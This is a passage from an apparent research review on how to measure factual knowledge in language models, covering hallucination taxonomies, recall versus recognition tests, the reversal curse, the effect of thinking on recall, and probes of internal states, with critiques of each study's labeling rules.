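Adding one instruction therefore relabelled most of the confabulations as expressed uncertainty. Under the rule, a single "I don't know" among hundreds of responses is enough for this. But a user who asked the original question might still have received a confident false answer. Kim and colleagues consider confident errors more dangerous because they give the reader no cue to check, so it is odd to exclude such cases from hallucinations because of a warning the user never saw.

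The criterion for a semantic illusion is just as loose, because one correct response is enough. For the median semantic illusion, only 17% of the paraphrases led Gemma to the correct answer, and only 13% led Llama to it. Some of these correct answers may be lucky guesses rather than signs that the model knew the fact and had misapplied it. Kim and colleagues found that the paraphrases didn't make the correct answer more probable on average, which is good evidence that they didn't hint at the answer but doesn't rule out luck.

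### What detection and correction methods achieve

If the labels reflect real differences, methods against hallucination should work better on some types of error than on others. Kim and colleagues tested 14 such methods. The table gives average results for the seven that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. "Corrected" is the share of detected errors that a method turned into correct answers.

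| Result | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, answer-only labels | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Missed, labels with the invitation | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, answer-only labels | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Corrected, labels with the invitation | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The differences in detection are uncertain, because the miss rates had standard deviations of 21 to 34 points across methods. The rise from 34.2% to 50.4% comes from a change in which errors were labeled confabulations. The invitation didn't affect the methods themselves, which saw only the original question in both cases. With the invitation, only the few errors on which the model never hedged were still labeled confabulations, and these were harder to detect.

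The difference in correction is much clearer, at about 30% against 4% or less. Methods that supply external knowledge did better on confabulations but corrected only about 20% of them, perhaps because they often failed to supply the missing fact.

The definitions may partly explain this result, since a confabulation is defined as an error that new prompts don't correct. Kim and colleagues respond that the methods never saw the paraphrases, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't use paraphrasing, but this only partly answers the concern. An error is labeled a semantic illusion only if the model answered the question correctly at least once, so almost any disturbance of the model should correct some semantic illusions. Asking again with a random paraphrase would correct the median semantic illusion 13% to 17% of the time, so a correction rate of 30% should be compared with a baseline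 of that kind, not with zero.

### Errors on facts that a model reliably recalls

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, work in the opposite direction. They start with questions that a model reliably gets right and look for prompts that make it fail. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ask each question with a neutral prompt, taking one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5.
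2. If all six answers are wrong, label the question as ignorance (HK−, a hallucination without knowledge). If all six are right, treat the fact as known. Leave out everything in between.
3. Ask the known questions again with a changed prompt. If the answer is now wrong, label it as an error despite knowledge (HK+).

Some of the changed prompts told the model to be truthful and accurate, and some imitated a particular kind of person asking for help. Another presented the model as Bob, a student who only needed to pass a test, and another contained three questions with false answers. Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B failed on 4% to 24% of the questions they had answered correctly six times out of six. The false answers caused the most errors, but even an instruction to be accurate caused some. Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox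 when told to be truthful.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the test with more natural prompts, and the models still failed on 4% to 11% of the known questions. Both studies also checked whether the two types of error respond differently to a remedy. The 2024 study added an instruction to answer factually. The 2025 study used steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it generates an answer. The vector points from the average activations for wrong answers towards those for right ones. These are the ranges of errors corrected across models and prompts:

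| Remedy | Ignorance | Error despite knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be factual (2024) | 1–3% | 9–51% |
| Steering, TriviaQA only (2025) | 5–7% | 13–21% |

This is good evidence that the groups differ in how easily a model can reach the right answer, but weaker evidence about why the remedies work. The factual instruction corrected 17% to 34% of the errors made under the truthful prompts, which already contained much the same instruction. Repeating it is unlikely to have given the model new guidance. Perhaps many other changes to the prompt would also correct these errors. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length in place of the instruction would test this.

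Simhi and colleagues argue that steering can succeed only when the model has the knowledge, because steering supplies no outside information. But steering could also produce a lucky guess. They also calculated a separate steering vector for each type of error, so one vector may simply have worked better than the other.

The questions that models got wrong despite knowing the answer varied greatly between models. In the 2024 study, two models' sets of known TriviaQA questions had an overlap of about 0.8 (questions in both sets divided by questions in either). For errors on facts that both models knew, the overlap was only 0.1 to 0.36. One model's errors of this kind are therefore a poor guide to another's.

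*HACK* also divides both groups by how certain the model was of its wrong answer, which gives four types. If the model has the fact, the error is called "certainty misalignment" when the model was certain and "hesitation" when it wasn't. If the model lacks the fact, the error is called an "uninformed guess" when the model was certain and "informed hedging" when it wasn't. The names can mislead, since an uninformed guess could be a false belief that the model repeats every time. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that 10% to 40% of errors made despite knowledge exceeded their threshold for certainty.

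### Why estimates of recoverable error differ

On TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered 66.0% of the questions correctly in all six attempts and 30.6% incorrectly in all six. Under the truthful prompts, it failed on 5.3% of the known questions, or 3.5% of all questions. Errors despite knowledge therefore made up about a tenth of the errors that the scheme labels. In the study by Kim and colleagues, which included a Llama model of the same version and size, 62% of errors were semantic illusions.

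The datasets differ somewhat, but most of the gap probably comes from the labeling rules. Simhi and colleagues require six correct answers out of six before they credit a model with knowing a fact, while a semantic illusion requires only one correct answer in hundreds of attempts. Six wrong answers under one prompt are enough to be labeled ignorance. A model that answers correctly in 13% of attempts, the median for Llama's semantic illusions, has a 43% chance of being wrong six times in a row. The "ignorance" group therefore probably contains many questions that the model would answer correctly if the prompt were worded differently.

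The table below applies four schemes to invented patterns of responses to the question of who makes the Volvo B58, with "Volvo Buses" as the only correct answer. For KScope, it assumes that the options are a long, fixed list of companies, because two equally common answers count as conflicting if there are other options but as "absent" if they are the only two. The schemes disagree most about the wrong answer that the model corrects only under some other wordings of the question.

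| Response pattern | Fang and Tang | Xiao and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Simhi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different wrong company each time, under every wording | Unconfident Unknown | absent | confabulation | ignorance |
| "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" equally often, under every wording | Maybe Known or Weakly Known, depending on the greedy answer | conflicting correct | semantic illusion if the original answer was "BMW", otherwise no error | usually left out |
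| "BMW" every time, under every wording | Confident Unknown | consistent wrong | confabulation | ignorance |
| "BMW" every time under the standard wording, "Volvo Buses" under one in five others | Confident Unknown | consistent wrong | semantic illusion | ignorance |
| "BMW" in 70% of responses and "I don't know" in 30%, under every wording | usually May Confident Unknown | consistent wrong | expressed uncertainty | ignorance |

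## Recognising an answer and recalling it

Nearly all the tests so far require recall, meaning the model must produce the answer itself. A recognition test puts the correct answer in the prompt and checks whether the model picks it out or confirms it. A model can pass one test and fail the other on the same fact, so anyone who says it knows the fact should specify which test they used.

### Guessing, elimination and missed facts

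A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without knowing the answer. Suppose it knows the answers to a share K of the questions and picks at random among k options on the rest. Its accuracy A is then K + (1 − K)/k, and solving for K gives the usual correction for guessing:

K = (A − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

By this formula, a model that scores 70% on questions with four options knows 60% of the answers and guessed another 10% correctly. But the formula assumes blind guessing. If the model can rule out two options whenever it doesn't know the answer, it guesses right half the time, and the same score means it knows only 40%.

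Some options are easy to rule out even without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3 4B to pick the correct answer from the options alone. It was right on 39% of the questions in MMLU, where blind guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it was right on 41%, where guessing gives 10%. If these rates replace 1/k in the formula, a score of 70% falls to about 51% on MMLU and 49% on MMLU-Pro. This correction is probably too severe for most models, since Qwen3 4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro before it was trained for the task.

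Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to use the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores were a good guide to free-text scores if the models reasoned only before they saw the options. Large models that could reason after seeing them tended to score much higher on multiple choice than on free text.

Yes-or-no questions need a correction too. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) subtracts the score a model would get by always giving whichever reply, yes or no, is correct more often. If nine in ten of the proposed answers are true, a model that always says yes scores 90%, so only the part of a score above 90% counts.

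Recall tests have the opposite weakness, because they miss stored facts that a model can produce only when the question is worded differently or after thinking. Accuracy can also drop between multiple-choice and open questions for reasons other than memory. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), removing the options from one day's news questions lowered accuracy by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, 15% for GPT-5 and 22% for GPT-4o-mini, even though these chatbots could search for the answers.

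Options can also mislead a model that would answer correctly without them. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) asked five models about audio recordings in both formats. In 19% of cases the model was right only in multiple choice, and in 6% it was right only in its open answer. Another 39% had partly correct open answers and were left out of the comparison. On one question, all five models gave the right answer without options, but four chose a more dramatic wrong option in multiple choice.

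### Ten questions about each fact

WikiProfile, the benchmark that Calderon and colleagues published in February 2026, tests the same facts in several ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted facts from Wikipedia pages, wrote the questions and used web search to discard those with more than one answer. If one question failed the check, the whole fact was dropped. This left 2,150 facts with ten questions each. One of them concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again:

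| Test | Questions | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 1 | The Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question with passage | 1 | The same passage, followed by a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question | 2 | Who formed Love and Money with three members of Friends Again? | Bobby Paterson |
| Reverse question | 2 | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three members of Friends Again? | Love and Money |
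| Multiple choice | 4 | The direct and reverse questions, each with four options | either |

Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking on and eight times with it off, which produced more than four million responses. A model passes a question if more than half of its responses are correct, leaving aside partly correct and unclear ones. A fact is encoded if the model passes either of the first two tests with thinking off, and known if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. The multiple-choice questions play no part in either definition. Together, the two definitions give five profiles:

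- Direct recall: the fact is encoded, and known without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the fact is encoded, but known only with thinking.
- Recall failure: the fact is encoded, but not known even with thinking.
- Encoding failure: the fact is neither encoded nor known.
- Inference without encoding: the fact is not encoded, but known with thinking. The model may have worked it out, or the encoding tests may have missed it.

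These are the percentages of facts in each profile for six of the models:

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
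| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Calderon and colleagues report that the strongest models encode 95% to 98% of the facts. The share that these models encode but can't recall directly is given as 25–33% in the introduction and 26–34% in the results. The second range is correctly rounded, since the second and third columns add up to 25.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. Even with thinking, these two models fail to recall 11% and 12% of the facts. GPT-5.2, a later model than GPT-5, falls outside all of these ranges.

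Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall has become the main bottleneck, and that larger models store more facts without necessarily getting better at recalling them. Their figures for Gemma 3 count against the second claim. Between the 1B and 27B versions, the share of encoded facts recalled directly rose from about 6% to 47%. Recall failures also rose, from 13.0% to 31.6% of all facts, but mostly because the larger model had encoded far more facts that it could fail to recall.

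Rare facts were harder to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with those from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points.

### How much of the gap comes from the rules

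A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all of four tests. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any test, with or without the passage, and that the results are independent. Then 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts will count as encoded and 0.9⁴ = 66% as known. These figures are close to those of the strongest models, even though the passage makes no difference in this example.

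The rules can also make a small difference between rare and popular facts look like a problem with recall. If the chance of passing a test is 96% for popular facts and 89% for rare ones, encoding falls from 99.8% to 98.8%, while knowledge falls from 85% to 63%. A small gap in encoding and a large gap in recall are therefore weak evidence that the trouble with rare facts is mainly in recalling them.

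Two of the paper's robustness checks help less than they seem to. In one, Calderon and colleagues raised the share of correct responses needed for a pass from 50% to as high as 99%, and the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. This makes lucky passes an unlikely explanation for the high encoding rates, but the check didn't change the one-in-two and four-in-four rules. In the other, they compared pass rates under the two wordings of each question and found no significant difference in 104 tests. But two wordings can have the same pass rate and still fail on different facts, in which case a rule requiring every pass rejects the most facts.

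The separate results for direct and reverse questions are more useful. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. The last figure would have been 74% if the failures in the two directions had overlapped as much as possible, and 61% if they had been independent. The failures therefore overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance, and requiring the model to pass in both directions accounts for a large part of the published gap.

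The results also give a rough estimate of how often GPT-5 fails when asked just one question about a fact it has encoded. At least one of the two direct wordings fails for 17.1% of these facts. If both wordings have the same pass rate, each fails for between half and all of that share, or 9% to 17% of the facts. For one reverse question, the same reasoning gives 13% to 26%. GPT-5 does fail to recall facts that it can produce after the passage, but considerably less often than "a third" suggests.

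The effect of thinking is some further evidence that the encoding label is meaningful. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and less than 20% of the facts that were not encoded. Recovery was judged by the same four questions for both groups, so the different rules for encoding and knowledge can't explain the contrast directly. But a model may have failed only one of the four questions about an encoded fact, and would need less help to recover that fact than one for which it failed every test.

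The existing questions allow a cleaner comparison, because the question with the passage is the direct question with about 100 words of Wikipedia in front of it. If one pass is required for each question, the difference between the two pass rates would show how much the passage helps.

### What the passage may give away

The passage could help a model infer an answer it never stored. Calderon and colleagues reduce this risk by turning off thinking and filtering the passages. Their filters kept 12,031 of 33,709 candidate answers. One filter rejects answers that a model could reach by common sense or an educated guess, such as "Iran" after a passage that gives the Persian name of the Strait of Hormuz.

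The examples in the filter's instructions suggest that it isn't very strict. One passage that it is supposed to accept describes a stadium in Athens that fell into disuse and, after refurbishment, hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the "first modern Olympics". A model that has learned where the 1896 Games took place, but nothing about the stadium, could work this out.

Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so being able to read the passages is not enough to infer most of the answers. But a stronger model has more related knowledge and may infer more. A good control would use facts that became true after a model's training data ended. If the model appeared to encode a tenth of those, the likely reason would be inference or guessing, and its score on older facts would need a similar correction, which would reclassify some apparent recall failures as encoding failures.

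### The reversal curse

Reverse questions test a weakness that Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported in GPT-3 and Llama 1. They fine-tuned the models on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that all kept the name and the description in the same order. The largest GPT-3 model then answered new questions about these facts with the following accuracy:

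| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the training text put the name before the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name when prompted with the description. Models can easily reverse a sentence that is in the prompt, so the problem lies in what they learn from training.

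Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they asked for the child of each parent it had named correctly, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. For instance, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but did not name him as her son. This comparison is less controlled, since the two rates cover different sets of questions and nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each order appeared in the training data. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from it tentative.

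The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, with names kept intact. This greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions.

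In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse than on direct questions when they had to recall the answer. In multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. The objection about unequal rules doesn't apply here, since a model had to pass both questions in each direction and format. The pattern also held when the researchers included facts that weren't encoded and when they compared answers of the same type.

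However, the inference overlooks that a multiple-choice question supplies the candidate answers. A model that has learned only that Love and Money's bassist was Bobby Paterson could check each band on the list and find that this one leads to his name, so it would pass the reverse question by using the fact in its original order. The result therefore shows that models can use the association when the question gives both names, which is weaker than having learned it in both directions. A good test would be to train models on Berglund's invented facts in one order only. If they still passed reversed multiple-choice questions, then passing would not require the reverse association.

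The wrong options may also differ in difficulty. In the reverse question about Paterson, for example, the question itself rules out one wrong option, Friends Again. The benchmark guards against blind guessing by moving the correct answer between positions and requiring the model to be right in more than half of its gradable responses. If all eight responses are gradable, a model that picks at random among four options passes about 3% of the time, but one that has ruled out two options and picks at random between the others passes 36% of the time.

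### Why thinking helps recall

Calderon and colleagues consider three ways thinking could help with simple facts. It could make the answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often. It could let the model derive the answer from other facts, or it could help the model reach the stored answer. More variety can't explain the results of models trained to think, because these models also became more consistent, getting nearly all eight responses right on more questions. When Gemma 3, which had no such training, was prompted to reason step by step, it more often got at least one response right but was less often consistently right.

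Derivation is harder to rule out. Calderon and colleagues argue that their questions need only one fact each and that thinking seldom recovers facts that aren't encoded. *Thinking to Recall*, by Gekhman and colleagues, supports the first point. It found no sign that thinking helped more on SimpleQA Verified questions that required several steps or reasoning than on the others, although fewer than 100 of the 1,000 questions were multi-step.

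Part of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. On EntityQuestions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 45.7% of the questions correctly without thinking, 55.4% after the repeated phrase "Let me think" and 56.9% after real thinking. The meaningless text therefore provided 87% of the gain in single-attempt accuracy on EntityQuestions, and it provided 77% on SimpleQA Verified.

The content of the thinking matters more when the model has many attempts. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. This list recovered most of the gain that thinking had given in the chance of at least one attempt being correct, and worked much better than filler of the same length. For example, the model correctly named the tenth king of Nepal when given the list, but named the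 seventh king when given filler.

Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming. Their filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the list. The model may therefore sometimes have been helped by recognising the answer as well as by priming. Measuring the gain separately for lists that don't contain the answer would show whether recognition contributed to it.

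Models are more likely to answer wrongly when their thinking contains false facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered SimpleQA Verified questions correctly 41.4% of the time when every checked fact in its thinking was true, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only attempts whose thinking contained facts, all of them true, would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

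Davidson and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort hardly changed how often GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models correctly answered questions about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. This doesn't necessarily contradict WikiProfile, which compares thinking with no thinking. Most of the benefit may come from the first stretch of thinking, and related facts may not help much in recalling an exact number.

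### How training separates recognition from recall

To track recognition and recall during training, Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to confirm the correct answer and reject a false one before they could produce the answer. When training continued on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

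The same gap appeared in GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort. For basketball games from around 2013, it produced the correct score 50% of the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. With equal numbers of true and false scores, this gives a recognition accuracy of 84%, or 68% after the correction for guessing. That is still higher than the 50% for recall, but recognition may require less knowledge. A model that can recall only who won, or roughly how many points a team scored, can reject some false scores without being able to produce the exact one.

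A model that confirms the correct answer may also confirm a wrong one. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to an invented fact and continued training, the models produced the new answer but confirmed both the new and the old. A recognition test should therefore include plausible false answers, particularly ones that used to be true.

In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning on a specialised subject lowered exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA from 65.03% to 43.95%, while scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks stayed level or rose slightly. Those benchmarks used different questions from TriviaQA, so this comparison alone can't show that the model still recognised the facts it no longer recalled.

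Training can also improve recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a model's own rare correct answers until the model gave them reliably without thinking. The method works only if the model occasionally samples the correct answer. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* found that similar training can teach models to think in ways that help them recall facts.

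### A hint between recall and recognition

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models only the first token of the correct answer and let them write the rest. They tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on three sets of English questions. When the answer was at least two tokens long, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

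Some of these corrections could be guesses. Anyone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might say Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore gave models either the correct first token or the start of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another city. The two starts in each pair had about the same probability under the model, and the test used only questions where the correct start was not among the model's likely candidates. In four models, the correct start led to the more confident continuation 60% to 67% of the time, against 50% by chance. This is good evidence that the models contained some information about many of these answers, but it is a weak signal for any single question.

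The signal was also too weak to identify the correct answer on its own. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, at least one of the resulting answers was correct for two-thirds of the questions. The model was more confident after the correct first character than after most of the others, but usually less confident than after its original, wrong one.

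## Knowledge read from a model's internal states

Tests of recall and recognition measure a model's knowledge from its replies. A probe uses the activations that produce those replies, so it might detect an answer that the model never gives. Comparing the two methods requires a definition of knowledge that works for both. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, defines knowledge of a question by how well a score from the model, such as a probability or a probe's output, ranks correct answers above incorrect ones.

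### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

The definition starts from all plausible answers to a question *q*, meaning everything of the right type, such as every company if the question asks for a manufacturer. Each correct answer *a* forms a pair with each incorrect answer *b*, and Ω is the set of these pairs. A scoring method S gives every answer a number, and knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number:

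K(q; S) = (number of pairs in Ω with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) ÷ (number of pairs in Ω)

The full measure averages K over all wordings of the question. Random scores would give a K of about one half. If every pair is in the right order, K is 1, and the model has perfect knowledge of the fact according to that scoring method.

For the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 9B had six candidate answers. Two were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong ("BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis"), which makes eight pairs. These are the results for four scoring methods:

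| Scoring method | Pairs won by "Volvo" | Pairs won by "Volvo Buses" | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 3 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Probability corrected for length | 2 | 0 | 2/8 |
| P(True) | 2 | 3 | 5/8 |
| Probe | 4 | 4 | 8/8 |

The correction for length hurts here because it lifts "BMW Group" just above "Volvo". Under P(True), "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", and a tie adds nothing to K. The probe's low scores don't affect K, which depends only on the order. However, one question is weak evidence, because a random ranking of these six answers has a 1 in 15 chance of putting both correct ones on top.

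The definition needs no threshold like the ε of the formal definitions, but K depends on the scoring method, so the table contains four values for the same model and fact. Gekhman and colleagues use this dependence to define hidden knowledge. They call a scoring method external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, as the first three do, and internal if it can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by a margin too large to be chance.

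### Results from three small models

The experiment tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. It was impossible to list every potential answer, such as every company or spouse, so the candidates were one greedy answer and 1,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. The researchers added the gold answer for the 64% of questions where it was not among them. They used one wording per question to save computation.

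The linear probe read the activations after the model had processed a question and a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, they used the greedy answer as the correct example and an answer sampled at temperature 2 as the wrong one. They left out questions the model couldn't answer because a probe trained on both kinds might learn to detect whether the model knows the answer, instead of which answer is right. They didn't test whether this would have happened.

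The probe had a higher average K than any external score for every model and every type of question. The best external score was always P(True), and the probe's K was on average 40% higher in relative terms, which could mean 0.7 for the probe and 0.5 for P(True). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, because P(True) did especially well on Llama.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. Yet in 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where no correct answer appeared in any form and the gold answer had a probability below 0.01. SliCK would probably label most of these questions Unknown.

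The table shows how often the top-ranked answer was correct, in percent:

| How the answer was chosen | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Probe, sampled answers only | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe, gold answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among sampled answers | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

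When the samples included a correct answer, the probe still scored a wrong one higher nearly half the time. Gemma had the largest gap in K, but adding the gold answer helped it least (by 3.9 points, against 9.1 for Llama and 11.9 for Mistral). A large relative gap may therefore result as much from poor external scores as from a good probe.

The prompts asked for only the answer, so "never sampled" applies to models that answer without thinking. Some of the missing answers might well have appeared if the models had been able to write something first. In *Thinking to Recall*, Qwen3-32B, the weakest of three models, had the largest relative gains from thinking, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that weaker models have more hidden knowledge.

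The comparison also favours the probe. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the study tested only three, and none of them were trained, whereas the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions. A classifier trained on the same questions to combine the three scores would still be external and might close part of the gap, while a better probe might widen it. The 40% estimate therefore applies only to this probe and these three scores.

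### A verdict lost at the threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in a model's output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, yes or no. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others had one change that made it invalid, such as an added "not". The model always answered "YES", so it was right exactly half the time.

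A probe nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing would score 0.5. To rule out memorised patterns, the researchers always tested the probe on a logical structure absent from its training data.

They then looked at the logits, the raw scores that the network gives to each token before converting them into probabilities. The margin is the logit of "YES" minus the logit of "NO", and the model answers "YES" whenever it is above zero. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, and it separated them from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, without a probe or any training. But it was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered "YES" every time even though its logits contained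 most of the information needed to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

Moving the cut-off to a single threshold fitted on other logical structures recovered much of the lost accuracy, raising it from 50% to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead raised accuracy to 81.9%. The examples lowered the average margin to almost exactly zero but changed the order of the margins much less. Across 90 variations of the prompt in five models, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93).

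The probe's advantage over the margin also shrank with size:

| Model | Accuracy of free answers | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

This is strong evidence that a yes-or-no test can badly underrate a model, and that researchers should check the logits before they conclude that a probe has found something new. But it doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. Moving a threshold is the same as adding a constant to every score, which doesn't change their order. If "Volvo Buses" scores below "BMW", it will still score below after 3 is added to both.

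*Inside-Out* had already compared its probe with a margin. It computed P(True) from the logits of only two options, correct and incorrect, so P(True) ranks answers in the same order as the difference between those logits. Its results should therefore be compared with the probe's remaining advantage over the margin in the logic task. That relative advantage is about 9% for the 0.6B model and 1% for the 8B model, compared with 14% to 57% for the models of similar size in *Inside-Out*.

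The tasks may account for the difference. In the logic task, the prompt contains everything needed to reach the verdict, while the Volvo question requires a stored fact. An 8B model's margin was also so nearly perfect that a probe could hardly improve on it. Villuri and colleagues also gave the 0.6B model a task it could only partly do, working out where an ant ends up after two or three moves on a grid. There the probe did much better than the margin, with an AUC of 0.704 against 0.587. The probe can't have relied on how plausible the stated position was, because every false position was the true end of some other path.

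### Surface features of the answers

The second objection is harder to dismiss. Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions themselves, which is closer to how researchers usually test probes, and then predicted which conclusions were correct. They compared probes with a simple classifier that saw only ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness. When answers were graded by keyword matching, the simple classifier had an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two stronger models graded the 4B model's answers, the simple classifier had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818 under strict grading, and 0.970 and 0.837 under lenient grading. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, so many of the errors were visible in the text.

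Fragments are a smaller problem in *Inside-Out*, whose candidates are mostly short names. It also avoids a common shortcut, which *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes. If a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can predict its errors fairly well by detecting the subject of the question. The subject is the same for every candidate answer to a question, so detecting it can't help a probe rank "Volvo Buses" above "BMW".

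Features of the answer can be enough to rank answers correctly. For the Volvo B58, a rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would put "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" first and score 8/8 without using a language model. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the whole gold answer, but not those that contained only part of it. Similar rules could work for other manufacturers, whose names often appear in their products' names, and for married couples who share a surname. They are less likely to help with authors or record labels, and the probe also did best on those questions.

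The probe could also have learned to score answers higher when they are worded like database entries. The correct training examples were greedy answers that matched Wikidata's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature high enough to produce odd phrasing. The gold answers that the researchers added by hand are database entries, so this shortcut would inflate the result for answers that were never sampled. It can't fully explain that result, because "BMW" is also worded like a database entry and got one of the probe's lowest scores. The probe also can't simply have learned to score likely answers higher, because the added answers were extremely unlikely.

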